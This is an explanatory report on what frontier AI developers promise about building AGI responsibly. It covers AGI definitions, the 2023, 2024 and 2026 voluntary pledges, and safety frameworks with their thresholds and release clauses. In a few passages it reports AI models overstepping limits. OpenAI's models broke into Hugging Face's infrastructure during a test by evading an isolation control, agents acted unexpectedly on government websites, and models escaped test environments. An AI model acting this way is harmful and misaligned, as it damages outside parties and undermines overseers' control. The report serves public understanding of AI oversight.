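# What frontier AI companies promise about building AGI responsibly, and how their statements about its timing are read

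## The companies, the word AGI, and a short history of the promises

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. There is no agreed test for it, but several companies are openly trying to build it. Their leaders say its timing is uncertain, and they promise to build it responsibly. The promises, most of them voluntary, cover testing models for dangerous abilities, holding a model back when its safeguards fall short, sharing the benefits, and cooperating with governments and rivals. OpenAI published an early set in 2018. In 2026, both OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic stopped or postponed some of their training, citing safety or security.

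These companies are frontier developers, which train AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, is the most explicit about its aim. In its Charter, a short statement of principles, OpenAI says it will "attempt to directly build safe and beneficial AGI", but would also consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped someone else do so. Google formed Google DeepMind by merging two of its laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind. On its website, Google DeepMind describes its aim more modestly as building "the next generation of AI systems safely and responsibly", but its researchers write about AGI by name.

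Anthropic makes the Claude models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), explains the company's reasoning that by building carefully and still succeeding, it can press competitors to copy its safer practices, an effect he calls the "Race to the Top". Meta named its AI division Meta Superintelligence Labs in 2025. Elon Musk presented xAI's work along with a prediction of "full AGI" by 2029, according to a press report that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, cites in its notes on the term. Microsoft and Amazon also train their own models.

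Chinese developers such as DeepSeek are not far behind American ones. Amodei says the American lead is rarely more than six to twelve months, in a passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). But METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies with published policies on severe risks, none of them Chinese.

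### Three definitions of the goal

OpenAI defined AGI in its Charter. Google DeepMind's wording comes from *Taking a responsible path to AGI*, a post by four of its researchers (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025). Amodei prefers the term "powerful AI", and his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* repeats a definition from his earlier essay *Machines of Loving Grace*.

| Source | Term | Core of the definition |
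|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Charter | AGI | "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" |
| Dragan and colleagues, Google DeepMind | AGI | AI "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks" |
| Amodei, Anthropic | powerful AI | "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields", plus further properties |

These similar-sounding definitions classify some systems differently. A system that handles most mental tasks as well as an ordinary person, but needs a human to start every step, is AGI under Google DeepMind's wording, since Dragan and colleagues treat the ability to act independently as something that developers might add to AGI. It is not AGI under OpenAI's wording, because it lacks autonomy and only matches people rather than outperforming them. A system that works unaided and does most paid office work better than the people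 who do it today probably meets OpenAI's definition, though people could argue over how much "economically valuable work" is physical. It may still fall well short of powerful AI. Amodei's examples of what powerful AI could do include proving unsolved theorems, writing extremely good novels and producing difficult codebases from scratch, and he imagines millions of copies running at once, a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

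Two executives who name the same year may therefore be predicting quite different things. For the same reason, the companies could disagree about whether AGI is near, and so about whether a promise that depends on its being near applies.

In 2023 Google DeepMind researchers proposed six grades in place of a single threshold for AGI: "No AI", "Emerging", "Competent", "Expert", "Virtuoso" and "Superhuman". They also separated systems that do one kind of task from general ones. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* quotes the lead author, Meredith Ringel Morris, who calls this a "very practical, empirical definition". Other definitions are economic. METR's references include reports that Microsoft and OpenAI had a financial definition of AGI, and that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, tied true AGI to economic growth of 10%.

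Superintelligence is a higher bar than AGI and means AI that far exceeds the best people in nearly every intellectual field. Speakers differ on how far. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) quotes one technology executive who requires only that it surpass the best human minds, and Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who writes of superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field".

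In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" wherever they would have written "artificial intelligence". The order applies the existing legal definition of AI to the new term. Giella reports that this definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives people set, which would include an email spam filter. A federal document about Super Intelligence may therefore have nothing to do with machines more intelligent than people.

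Many people expect recursive self-improvement to take AI from AGI to superintelligence, or to bring both sooner. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, the best-known early statement of the idea is from I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a sufficiently advanced machine could improve its own design and rapidly surpass human intelligence. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) quotes Anthropic using the term strictly, for AI that can "autonomously design, build and train more capable successors". According to eWeek's *Anthropic Warning*, Anthropic said in June 2026 that the industry had not yet met that standard.

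Three months later Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen". Some of the apparent reversal comes from Amodei using the term more loosely, to mean AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI. This looser sense is more useful because it describes AI doing a growing share of the work of building more capable AI, and one can try to measure that share. Full recursive self-improvement is then the end point, where people do none of that work.

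### The stages at which a promise can apply

A company makes a frontier model in stages, and it matters a good deal which of them a promise covers.

Pretraining is the first stage of training and usually the largest. The model learns to predict huge quantities of text and other data, which makes it knowledgeable but still hard to use. Anthropic postponed this stage for its next model in November 2026. Later training makes the model easier to use. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and is scored on the results. In August 2026, OpenAI disclosed a partial pause in this later training. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks* describes a two-week stop to reinforcement learning for the latest models meant for release. The largest planned run stayed on hold for longer, while smaller training runs continued.

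In the policies that METR compared, companies typically schedule evaluations during training and before and after deployment. Outsiders also do some of the testing. Claims Journal's *Google, Microsoft to Give US Agency Early Access to AI Models* (2026) reports that Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May 2026 to let the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation examine models before release, as OpenAI and Anthropic already did.

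The company then uses the model for its own research and coding, possibly before any customer has access, and releases it to the public last.

A promise about release is the easiest for outsiders to check, but a model can cause harm before it is released. In July, during an internal test of hacking ability, OpenAI's models broke into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, another AI company, and the incident led to OpenAI's first pause of 2026. A promise that covered only released products would not have applied. METR found such a gap in March 2025, when Amazon and the South Korean company Naver had set conditions for halting deployment but none for halting development. A company with such a policy could comply with it and still train, and use in-house, a model it considered too dangerous to sell.

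### The promises in order

- April 2018: OpenAI published its Charter, with a clause offering to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first.
- July 2023: Seven companies, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta among them, gave the White House a first set of voluntary pledges on safety and security.
- 19 September 2023: Anthropic (2023) put into effect its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first example of a safety framework, which is a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does on finding them.
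- May 2024: Sixteen companies agreed at a summit in Seoul to publish frameworks of this kind, and four more joined later.
- 24 February 2026: Anthropic brought in version 3.0 of its policy, which it called a "comprehensive rewrite", and amended it three more times by the end of May.
- July 2026: OpenAI halted development of its models after disclosing the Hugging Face attack, by the account of Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*.
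- 18 August 2026: OpenAI said it was slowing model development while it overhauled its research and training systems, according to Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026).
- September 2026: Amodei called for pacing, which means slowing the growth of capabilities without stopping it so that safety work can keep up, and committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside the company with access like an employee's.
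- Late September 2026: OpenAI paused training again after its agents had acted in unexpected ways on US government websites, and said it would resume only once it was confident of having additional safeguards.
- 29 September 2026: President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary set of safety practices whose signatories, as Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, lists them, were Musk, Amodei, the heads of Google, Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia, and OpenAI's president.
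- 30 November 2026: Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and said that no incident lay behind the decision.

Up to the summer of 2026, the list consists of documents. After that, it also includes things the companies did or stopped doing. The dates alone can't show that the companies acted because of the documents. OpenAI's halts followed embarrassing incidents, which might have forced a company that had promised nothing to do the same. Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it remains free to pause development even where its policy does not require it, so a pause by Anthropic is not in itself evidence that the policy required one.

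### AI in December 2026

Frontier models now work as agents that, given a goal, write code, run experiments and use other software for long stretches with little help. *Research acceleration* (2026), which OpenAI published on 6 September, announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that in October agents finished, without human help, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring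 training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. At Anthropic, Claude had written over 80% of the code that the company merged as of May, eWeek reports. More code does not mean proportionally faster progress, and OpenAI expects research as a whole to speed up by less than these measures increase. But Amodei says progress across the field accelerated drastically from around the summer of 2026, mainly because AI is helping to build AI.

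People at OpenAI still set the research priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. The companies' promises are supposed to govern such decisions, and the same companies issue the forecasts of how much time is left to make them. This raises the questions of what the companies' statements mean and whether they change what the companies build and when.

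## What counts as a commitment

A company can break its word only if it gave it, and much of what frontier developers publish about safety promises nothing. A commitment is a public statement that binds its maker to a stated future action, so that others can tell whether the maker broke it. Other kinds of statement often appear in the same documents and sound much the same. Here is one subject, outside testing of models, in six invented forms:

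- Commitment: "We will let an outside laboratory test every new model before we release it."
- Value statement: "We believe outside scrutiny makes AI safer."
- Forecast: "Outside testing will be routine across the industry by 2028."
- Plan: "We are working towards outside testing of our models."
- Recommendation to others: "Every developer should let outsiders test its models."
- Legal duty: a statute that requires outside testing before release.

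If the company then releases a model that no outsider has tested, it breaks its commitment and, where the statute exists, the law. Its value statement looks insincere and its forecast may turn out wrong, but neither obliges it to do anything. It can drop a plan when circumstances change. The recommendation is the easiest to mistake for a commitment because the company making it is itself a developer. Ignoring its own advice is hypocritical, but the company never said it would follow that advice. A legal duty, unlike a commitment, also applies to companies that never agreed to it, and they cannot withdraw it.

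OpenAI's aim to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028 is a plan. The clause in its Charter about assisting a rival that comes close to AGI first is a conditional commitment (also called an if-then commitment), which is a promise of the form "if X happens, we will do Y". X is the trigger, which can be an event or a measured capability.

### Six questions to put to a text

1. Who promises? A signed company document binds more clearly than a remark by its chief executive in an interview.
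2. To whom? A customer with a contract can complain to some effect if the company breaks its word. "Humanity" can't.
3. What act? Publishing test results is an act. "Prioritizing safety" is hardly one.
4. On what trigger? Some promises apply from the day the company makes them. Others wait for an event, and if the wording of the event is loose enough, the promise may never fall due.
5. Who judges whether the trigger has occurred? It may be the company, an auditor, a government or anyone who reads the news.
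6. What does a breach cost? The answer may be a fine, a lost contract, some embarrassment or nothing.

A statement is a commitment only if readers can identify who made it and what act it promises. How far an outsider should rely on it depends partly on what triggers it, who decides whether the trigger has been met, and what happens if it is broken.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it or going back on it. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling explained why people might want to face a penalty for breaking their own promises. He pointed out that one of a corporation's legal privileges is the "right" to be sued. A company that nobody could sue would struggle to borrow money or sign a contract, because no one would have a reason to believe its promises.

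In a hypothetical case, a company has promised to hold back a new model if a test finds that it could help someone build a biological weapon, and the test finds that it could. Releasing the model on schedule is worth $500 million to the company, and releasing it later, after repairs, is worth $300 million. If there is no penalty for breaking the promise, the company gains $200 million by breaking it, and anyone who knows the figures will expect it to. A $50 million penalty wouldn't change this, since the company would still make $450 million by releasing on schedule. A $250 million penalty would leave it with only $250 million, so it would do better to wait, and the promise would be believable without the company becoming any more virtuous.

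The penalty also has to be likely. If outsiders have only an even chance of discovering the breach, a penalty of $250 million has an expected cost of $125 million, and the company again does better to release. The penalty would then have to be more than $400 million for the company to do better by keeping its promise. So a promise needs a much larger penalty behind it if outsiders can't check whether it was kept.

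Promises that are expensive to break also help outsiders tell which companies would delay a dangerous model. Suppose a company that breaks its promise is certain to be caught and fined $250 million, a bad test result is as likely as not, and customers give any company that promises $60 million of extra business. A company that would delay a dangerous model anyway loses nothing by promising and gains the $60 million. A company that would prefer to release the model expects the promise to cost $100 million, because it has a 50% chance of having to delay at a cost of $200 million. That is more than it would gain, so it doesn't promise. Without the penalty, both companies could promise at no cost, and customers would learn nothing from the promise.

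In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), the political scientist James Fearon distinguished two ways governments make their threats credible. Leaders tie their hands when they do something that will hurt them only if they back down, such as making a public pledge that voters would punish them for abandoning. They sink costs when they spend money up front that they can't recover whatever happens next, as in mobilizing troops. In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands, even though this makes war more likely by making it harder for them to retreat.

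A company ties its hands when it signs a contract with penalties. It sinks costs when it delays a training run or pays for a large safety team. That spending is evidence that the company cares about safety, but it gives the company no new reason to keep its next promise, because the money is gone either way. A company that ties its hands, however, may be bound to do something that has turned out to be unwise, which is the best reason companies have for keeping the right to amend their promises.

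Cheap talk can sometimes be informative. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much one party can tell another through such talk when their interests differ. In an AI version of their model, an AI system's danger is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and only the company knows it. A government chooses how strictly to regulate, on the same scale. The government wants strictness to equal the danger, the company wants it 0.1 lower, and each side's loss is the square of the difference between the chosen strictness and the strictness it wants.

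If the government took exact reports at face value, the company would understate the danger by 0.1 every time, and the government would learn to discount its reports. The most the company can credibly convey is whether the danger is above or below 0.7. The government responds to "above" with a strictness of 0.85 and to "below" with 0.35, the midpoints of the two ranges. A company whose model has a danger of exactly 0.7 would like a strictness of 0.6, which is equally far from both responses, so companies on either side of the line have no reason to lie. Once the strictness the two sides want differs by 0.25 or more, a statement that is as easy to make when false as when true conveys no information.

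Although the model is about facts rather than promises, the same limits apply to a promise that a company can break without consequences, because such a promise is at best a report of what the company currently intends.

### Three pledges made with governments

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies, including IBM and Nvidia, joined that September. The companies promised to have insiders and outsiders attack their models before release to find weaknesses (red-teaming). They also promised to share information about risks, guard the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of unreleased models, reward people who report flaws, develop ways to mark AI-made sound and images, and publish reports on what their models can and cannot do. The last two promises, to prioritize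 research on risks to society and to build AI that helps with society's greatest challenges, are closer to value statements.

The pledges covered only models more powerful than the best then available, and the companies intended them to last until regulation on substantially the same subjects came into force. The pledges did not require a company to stop if it found a model dangerous, so it could publish a report on the danger and release the model anyway without breaking its pledge.

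The pledge announced at the Seoul summit in May 2024 filled that gap. In *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company agreed to set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would become intolerable, and to explain how it would keep the risks below them. If it could not do so, "in the extreme" it would not develop or deploy the model. This is the only one of the three pledges that contains a promise to stop. The companies were also to publish their safety frameworks by the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025. The sixteen original signatories included one Chinese company, Zhipu.

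However, each company sets its own thresholds. The companies agreed to take advice from "trusted actors", including their home governments where appropriate, but nobody else has to approve the thresholds. A company that sets its threshold very high may never reach it.

The third pledge is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026, a page of text and a page of signatures. The document's own title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), which quotes it at length. President Trump signed it, as did the leaders of six companies, but Microsoft and Amazon, which had joined both earlier pledges, did not. The accord has four layers of controls and audits:

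- Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its makers intend) during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity, and that keep models from hacking into systems.
- An internal team that checks whether those controls work and sees that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls.
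- An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of them and sees that the company fixes what they find.

Reporters disagreed about whether the accord was a recommendation, a commitment or a mandate. Deutscher treats the four layers as recommendations. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, writes that companies "should" establish them but also that the signatories committed themselves to the measures. Webindia123 describes the document as "mandating" them. The text gives each reading some support. It opens with a value statement, that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". It ends with a suggestion that it may eventually make sense to turn the steps into law, and a statement that, required or not, "each of our companies are committed to doing this". That last clause makes the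 accord a commitment for at least the six companies that signed, though it remains a recommendation for other developers.

What the companies committed to is less clear. The internal team and the outside auditor are to check that the controls are "operating as intended", but each company decides how its controls are intended to operate. A company with lax controls could therefore pass its audit if they worked as designed. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objects on similar grounds that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

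The first layer looks more demanding, because it is meant to ensure that models do not break into systems, and the public sometimes finds out when they do. Mascellino notes that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed incidents in which models went beyond their test environments. But a company can keep a promise to have controls even if the controls fail. Deutscher recounts that the OpenAI model that attacked Hugging Face got around an internal mechanism meant to isolate it from the web. OpenAI therefore already had a control of the right kind. Deutscher adds that the companies had already adopted several of the practices. A promise to continue them might prevent backsliding, but it doesn't require anything new.

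Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to "a constitution". The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) notes that the accord has no stated consequences for a company that ignores it.

| Question | White House, July 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 | White House, September 2026 |
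|---|---|---|---|
| Who promises? | Seven companies, then eight more | Sixteen companies, then four more | Six companies |
| To whom? | The US government and the public | The British and South Korean governments, which announced the pledge, and the public | President Trump, customers and the public |
| What act? | Test models before release, share information, protect weights, publish reports | Publish a framework with thresholds, and stop if risks cannot be kept below them | Set up four layers of controls and audits, and fix the problems they reveal |
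| On what trigger? | A new model more powerful than those of mid-2023 | For stopping, a risk that the company cannot keep below its threshold | None for setting up the layers; for repairs, a problem that they reveal |
| Who judges the trigger? | The company | The company, with some outside advice | The company's own teams and board committee, and an outside auditor |
| What does a breach cost? | No stated penalty | No stated penalty | No stated penalty |

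The later pledges are stronger than the earlier ones in some ways and weaker in others. The accord involves an outside auditor and the board, so it is better than the Seoul pledge on who judges compliance. But it has no thresholds and no promise to stop, so the auditor has less to judge.

### Promises that are hard to classify

A promise with no deadline still seems to count as a commitment, though a weak one that becomes firmer with time. If a company says it will hire an outside auditor but doesn't say when, it can always tell critics that it hasn't done so yet. On a strict reading this is not a commitment, because there is never a day on which the company has broken it. But when a contract gives no date, courts commonly read in a reasonable time, and readers of a public promise can do the same. The accord's four layers have no deadline in the wording that Webindia123 reproduces. A signatory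 without an outside auditor at the end of 2026 could plausibly say it was still looking for one, but by the end of 2028 that would be hard to believe. A promise never to do something needs no date, because the company can break it on any day.

With some promises, such as the Seoul promise to stop, only the company that made the promise judges when it applies. The company can break the promise openly, by finding that a model's risks are above its threshold and carrying on anyway, or quietly, by persuading itself that the risks are lower than they are. Outsiders might notice an open breach, but they can detect a quiet one only if they see the evidence that the company saw. The breach in the earlier example had an even chance of being discovered, and the chance here may be much lower. The promise still counts as a commitment if the company publishes its threshold and its reasons for thinking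 a model's risks are below it, because others can then check the reasoning. If it publishes neither, it has promised little more than to do what it thinks best.

A company that can amend its promise at will need never breach it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company has amended repeatedly, raises this difficulty. Even so, the company must either do what it said or announce publicly that it no longer promises to. If it announces a change, people will ask why. That question is hardest to answer when the condition that triggers the promise has just been met and the motive is obvious, and easiest when the company amends early, while the matter still seems remote. A rule that no amendment takes effect for, say, ninety days would make the promise firm for ninety days at a time. The Seoul signatories accepted a milder rule, that they would explain changes of approach in public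 updates.

So all three can be commitments, but only if outsiders can reasonably infer a date, see a published threshold, or get notice of a change. Otherwise, the statement is closer to a plan.

### What a vague promise can still do

None of the three pledges specifies a penalty. ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026) quotes Lina Khan, former chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, calling self-regulation by large technology companies "a proven failure". But a pledge without a stated penalty isn't necessarily cheap talk, because the penalty can come from outside the text. The leaders Fearon describes tie their hands by exposing themselves to voters' anger, which no treaty mentions. A vague promise can work the same way if it gives people grounds for complaint they would otherwise lack.

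Employees are one such group, because an engineer who objects to skipping a safety check is in a stronger position if the head of the company has signed a document that promises such checks. The press is another. Duball writes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that, on the day of the accord, the New York Times reported from company emails that OpenAI had disregarded staff concerns about cybersecurity months before the Hugging Face attack. That story would have been damaging without any accord, but after the accord a similar story could also be about a broken promise. Journalists can also ask each signatory who its outside auditor is.

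Courts could use a vague promise in two ways. US law forbids companies to deceive consumers, so a company that advertises safeguards it does not have risks legal action, although Duball notes that Trump left out the FTC when listing the agencies that would deal with wrongdoing. In negligence cases, American courts also treat an industry's usual practice as evidence of what reasonable care requires. Six leading companies have written that outside audits are "critical", and a plaintiff could quote that against any of them that went without one. These uses are still mostly hypothetical. The class action over the Hugging Face attack, as Duball describes it, relies on California statutes and not on anything OpenAI promised.

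A loosely worded commitment can also lead to a stricter one. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomes the accord as a path toward a standard for self-regulation but finds that it leaves other questions unanswered. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called it "a start and an accord that the whole industry could come to", as reported in The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard 'super intelligence'* (2026). Some signatories might have refused to sign a more precise text. Amodei, who wants far more than the accord contains, signed it and also called it only "a start".

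The opposing worry is that these first promises will take the place of legislation. Duball describes the accord as a stopgap for federal legislation, which Trump opposes, and Basu reports that David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, treated it as mission accomplished. A vague promise is better than silence if employees, journalists and courts can use it, but if it also persuades legislators that they don't need to act, it could leave the companies less constrained than if they had promised nothing.

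## Safety thresholds, and the clauses that release a company from them

Frontier developers have made their most detailed promises in their safety frameworks, the policies that the Seoul signatories agreed to publish. In a framework, the company names a capability that could cause a catastrophe, sets a threshold for it, tests its models, and requires safeguards for any model that reaches the threshold. If the safeguards are not ready, the company is supposed to stop. Many frameworks also have a release clause, which lets the company set a promise aside, for instance if a rival has not made the same promise.

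### From a dangerous capability to a halt

The ability to help with biological weapons is a good capability to trace through the chain, because OpenAI and Anthropic have both publicly described most of the steps.

The first step in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (second version, 15 April 2025) is deciding which capabilities to track. OpenAI tracks a capability only if it can describe a plausible route from it to severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The risk must also be measurable, new compared with what people could do with the tools of about 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Under these criteria, OpenAI tracks help with biological weapons but no longer tracks persuasion.

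OpenAI sets two thresholds. A model reaches "High" if it gives a novice, someone with only basic relevant training, meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches "Critical" if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one, or if it can use connected equipment to carry out the whole process of making a biological threat without human intervention. Anthropic draws similar lines in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Its lower threshold concerns help for people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree. Its upper threshold concerns a model that could stand in for one of the few hundred specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit.

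Small changes in wording can move a threshold. In version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the upper threshold was a model that could "significantly help" expert-backed teams make weapons with far worse effects than COVID-19. In May 2026, Anthropic lowered the required severity to effects comparable to COVID-19's, but raised the required capability from helping a team to replacing a world-leading specialist. An outsider can't readily tell whether the threshold is now easier or harder to reach.

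OpenAI then runs automated tests, with threshold scores set in advance, on a version of the model that rarely refuses requests, because a determined attacker might bypass the refusals. If the results are worrying, it can commission deeper work, such as laboratory studies. It treats any result as a lower bound on the model's abilities, because people keep finding better ways to draw them out.

Anthropic found that this step did not give clear answers, a situation it calls a "zone of ambiguity". Its models now pass most of the biology tests that are quick and easy to run, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high either. Anthropic also supported an extensive laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had appeared by the time such studies finished.

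Somebody therefore has to make a judgment. At OpenAI, an internal group of leaders called the Safety Advisory Group weighs the evidence and makes a recommendation, which the company's leadership, overseen by a board committee, can accept or reject. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide.

A model judged to have reached the threshold needs safeguards. In May 2025, Anthropic switched on a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) for the relevant models before it was certain that they had reached it. The protections include measures against theft of the models' weights and classifiers, AI systems that screen questions and answers for dangerous content. Anthropic also pays outsiders to find jailbreaks, tricks that get past a model's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, in October 2026 the company met a goal of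 finding jailbreaks itself at least as well as all those outsiders combined. Safeguards also include watching who uses the model. McPhillips (2026), in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, reports that the company blocked multiple accounts whose activity could have supported bioweapons development.

The last step is to halt. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model that has reached High until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, though it may keep training the model. At Critical, it promises to halt development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. Anthropic made a similar promise but has since withdrawn it.

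OpenAI's wording at the Critical threshold is weaker than it first appears, because the halt lasts only until OpenAI itself has specified the safeguards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique posted when the second version came out, argues that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI does not state how sure it must be that its safeguards work.

The question became practical in the summer of 2026, in cybersecurity rather than biology. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach Critical. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra had reached it. OpenAI had written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model got that far. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports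 that the company was still rewriting the framework on 18 August, when it already had a model that might be Critical.

### Five frameworks compared

Google DeepMind calls its policy the Frontier Safety Framework, Meta calls its policy the Frontier AI Framework, and xAI calls its policy the Risk Management Framework. The table uses the versions these three companies published in 2025. Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework was in force when the company began rewriting it. OpenAI (2026) also published a Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to address legal requirements in California and the European Union, but kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation.

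| Company and version | Thresholds | Halting condition | Who decides | Release clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 3.4, 8 July 2026 | Known and novel chemical or biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | Delay if Anthropic is clearly in the lead, or if its safeguards fall short of those of rivals that are all demonstrably careful | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; the board and a trust must also approve if rivals' risks are a major reason to proceed | No promise to delay if a close rival is careless |
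| OpenAI, 2, 15 April 2025 | High and Critical levels for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement | No deployment at High without safeguards; no further development at Critical until OpenAI has specified them | Leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | May lower its safeguards if a rival's high-risk model lacks comparable ones |
| Google DeepMind, 3, September 2025 | "Critical Capability Levels" for weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, AI research and misalignment | No general release until the company judges the case for safety adequate | Internal governance bodies | Presents its measures as recommendations that work only if the whole industry adopts them |
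| Meta, 1.1, February 2025 | High and Critical risk from cyberattacks and from chemical and biological weapons | No release at High; stop development at Critical | Senior leaders | Critical covers only a model that would "uniquely" enable the harm |
| xAI, August 2025 | The model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions, for example on biological weapons | No promise to halt development; may shut a system down in an emergency | xAI staff responsible for each risk | Little to release, as there is no promise to halt |

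In all five cases the company itself decides whether a model has crossed the line.

Meta's use of "uniquely" acts as a release clause, though it doesn't mention rivals. If another company's model already makes the same attack possible, Meta's model does not uniquely enable it, and the duty to stop development may never arise. Unlike the other thresholds, which mostly concern what a model is able to do, xAI's measures whether the model refuses to answer. A model that refuses 96 of 100 questions about biological weapons would pass, even if a simple jailbreak would get it to answer all 100 correctly.

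### OpenAI's clause about less careful rivals

OpenAI's written policy allows it to lower the safeguards it requires in an area, such as biology, if another developer releases a model with High capability in that area and almost no protection against misuse. Anyone who wants dangerous help could then go to the rival, so OpenAI's own safeguards would prevent less harm. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that the rival has released such a model and judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also publicly acknowledge the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support that claim.

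OpenAI's requirement that its safeguards stay more protective than a rival's prevents one kind of race to the bottom. If two companies both followed this rule, they could not take turns undercutting each other. The rule does much less if the rival has no safeguards, since almost any safeguards would then satisfy it.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group also considers the risk that other companies' models already pose when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI did not promise to acknowledge this publicly. Outsiders could therefore see a formal change in the required safeguards, but might not notice if the company accepted weaker ones because a rival's model was already on the market.

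### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2026

In the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (September 2023), Anthropic promised to pause training or delay deployment whenever its ability to build more capable models outpaced its ability to make them safe. Version 2.2 (2025) still described the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards.

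The promise had exceptions from the start. In 2023 Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI very recklessly. In October 2024 it added a footnote, similar to OpenAI's clause, under which it might lower its own requirements if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards and so created a serious risk for the world. Anthropic therefore overstated the old policy a little when it later described it as a promise made regardless of what others did.

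Anthropic also loosened the policy's requirements while keeping the promise. Version 2.0 extended the time allowed between rounds of testing from three months to six, and replaced tests fixed in advance with a duty to argue that a model was far enough from the threshold. Version 2.1 dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. Version 2.2 no longer required ASL-3 security to protect against theft by sophisticated insiders, because Anthropic thought jailbreaks by many users were a more likely route to a biological attack. This change took effect on 14 May 2025, the same month Anthropic activated ASL-3 and so had to meet the standard.

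Version 3.0, of 24 February 2026, removed the general promise to pause. Anthropic gave three reasons. Ambiguous test results made it hard to persuade anyone else that a threshold had been passed. The political climate in the United States had turned towards competitiveness, and governments had acted slowly. A single company might also be unable to put in place the safeguards that the most capable models would need. For this last reason, Anthropic cited a RAND report on protecting model weights, which describes security against the most capable states as "currently not possible".

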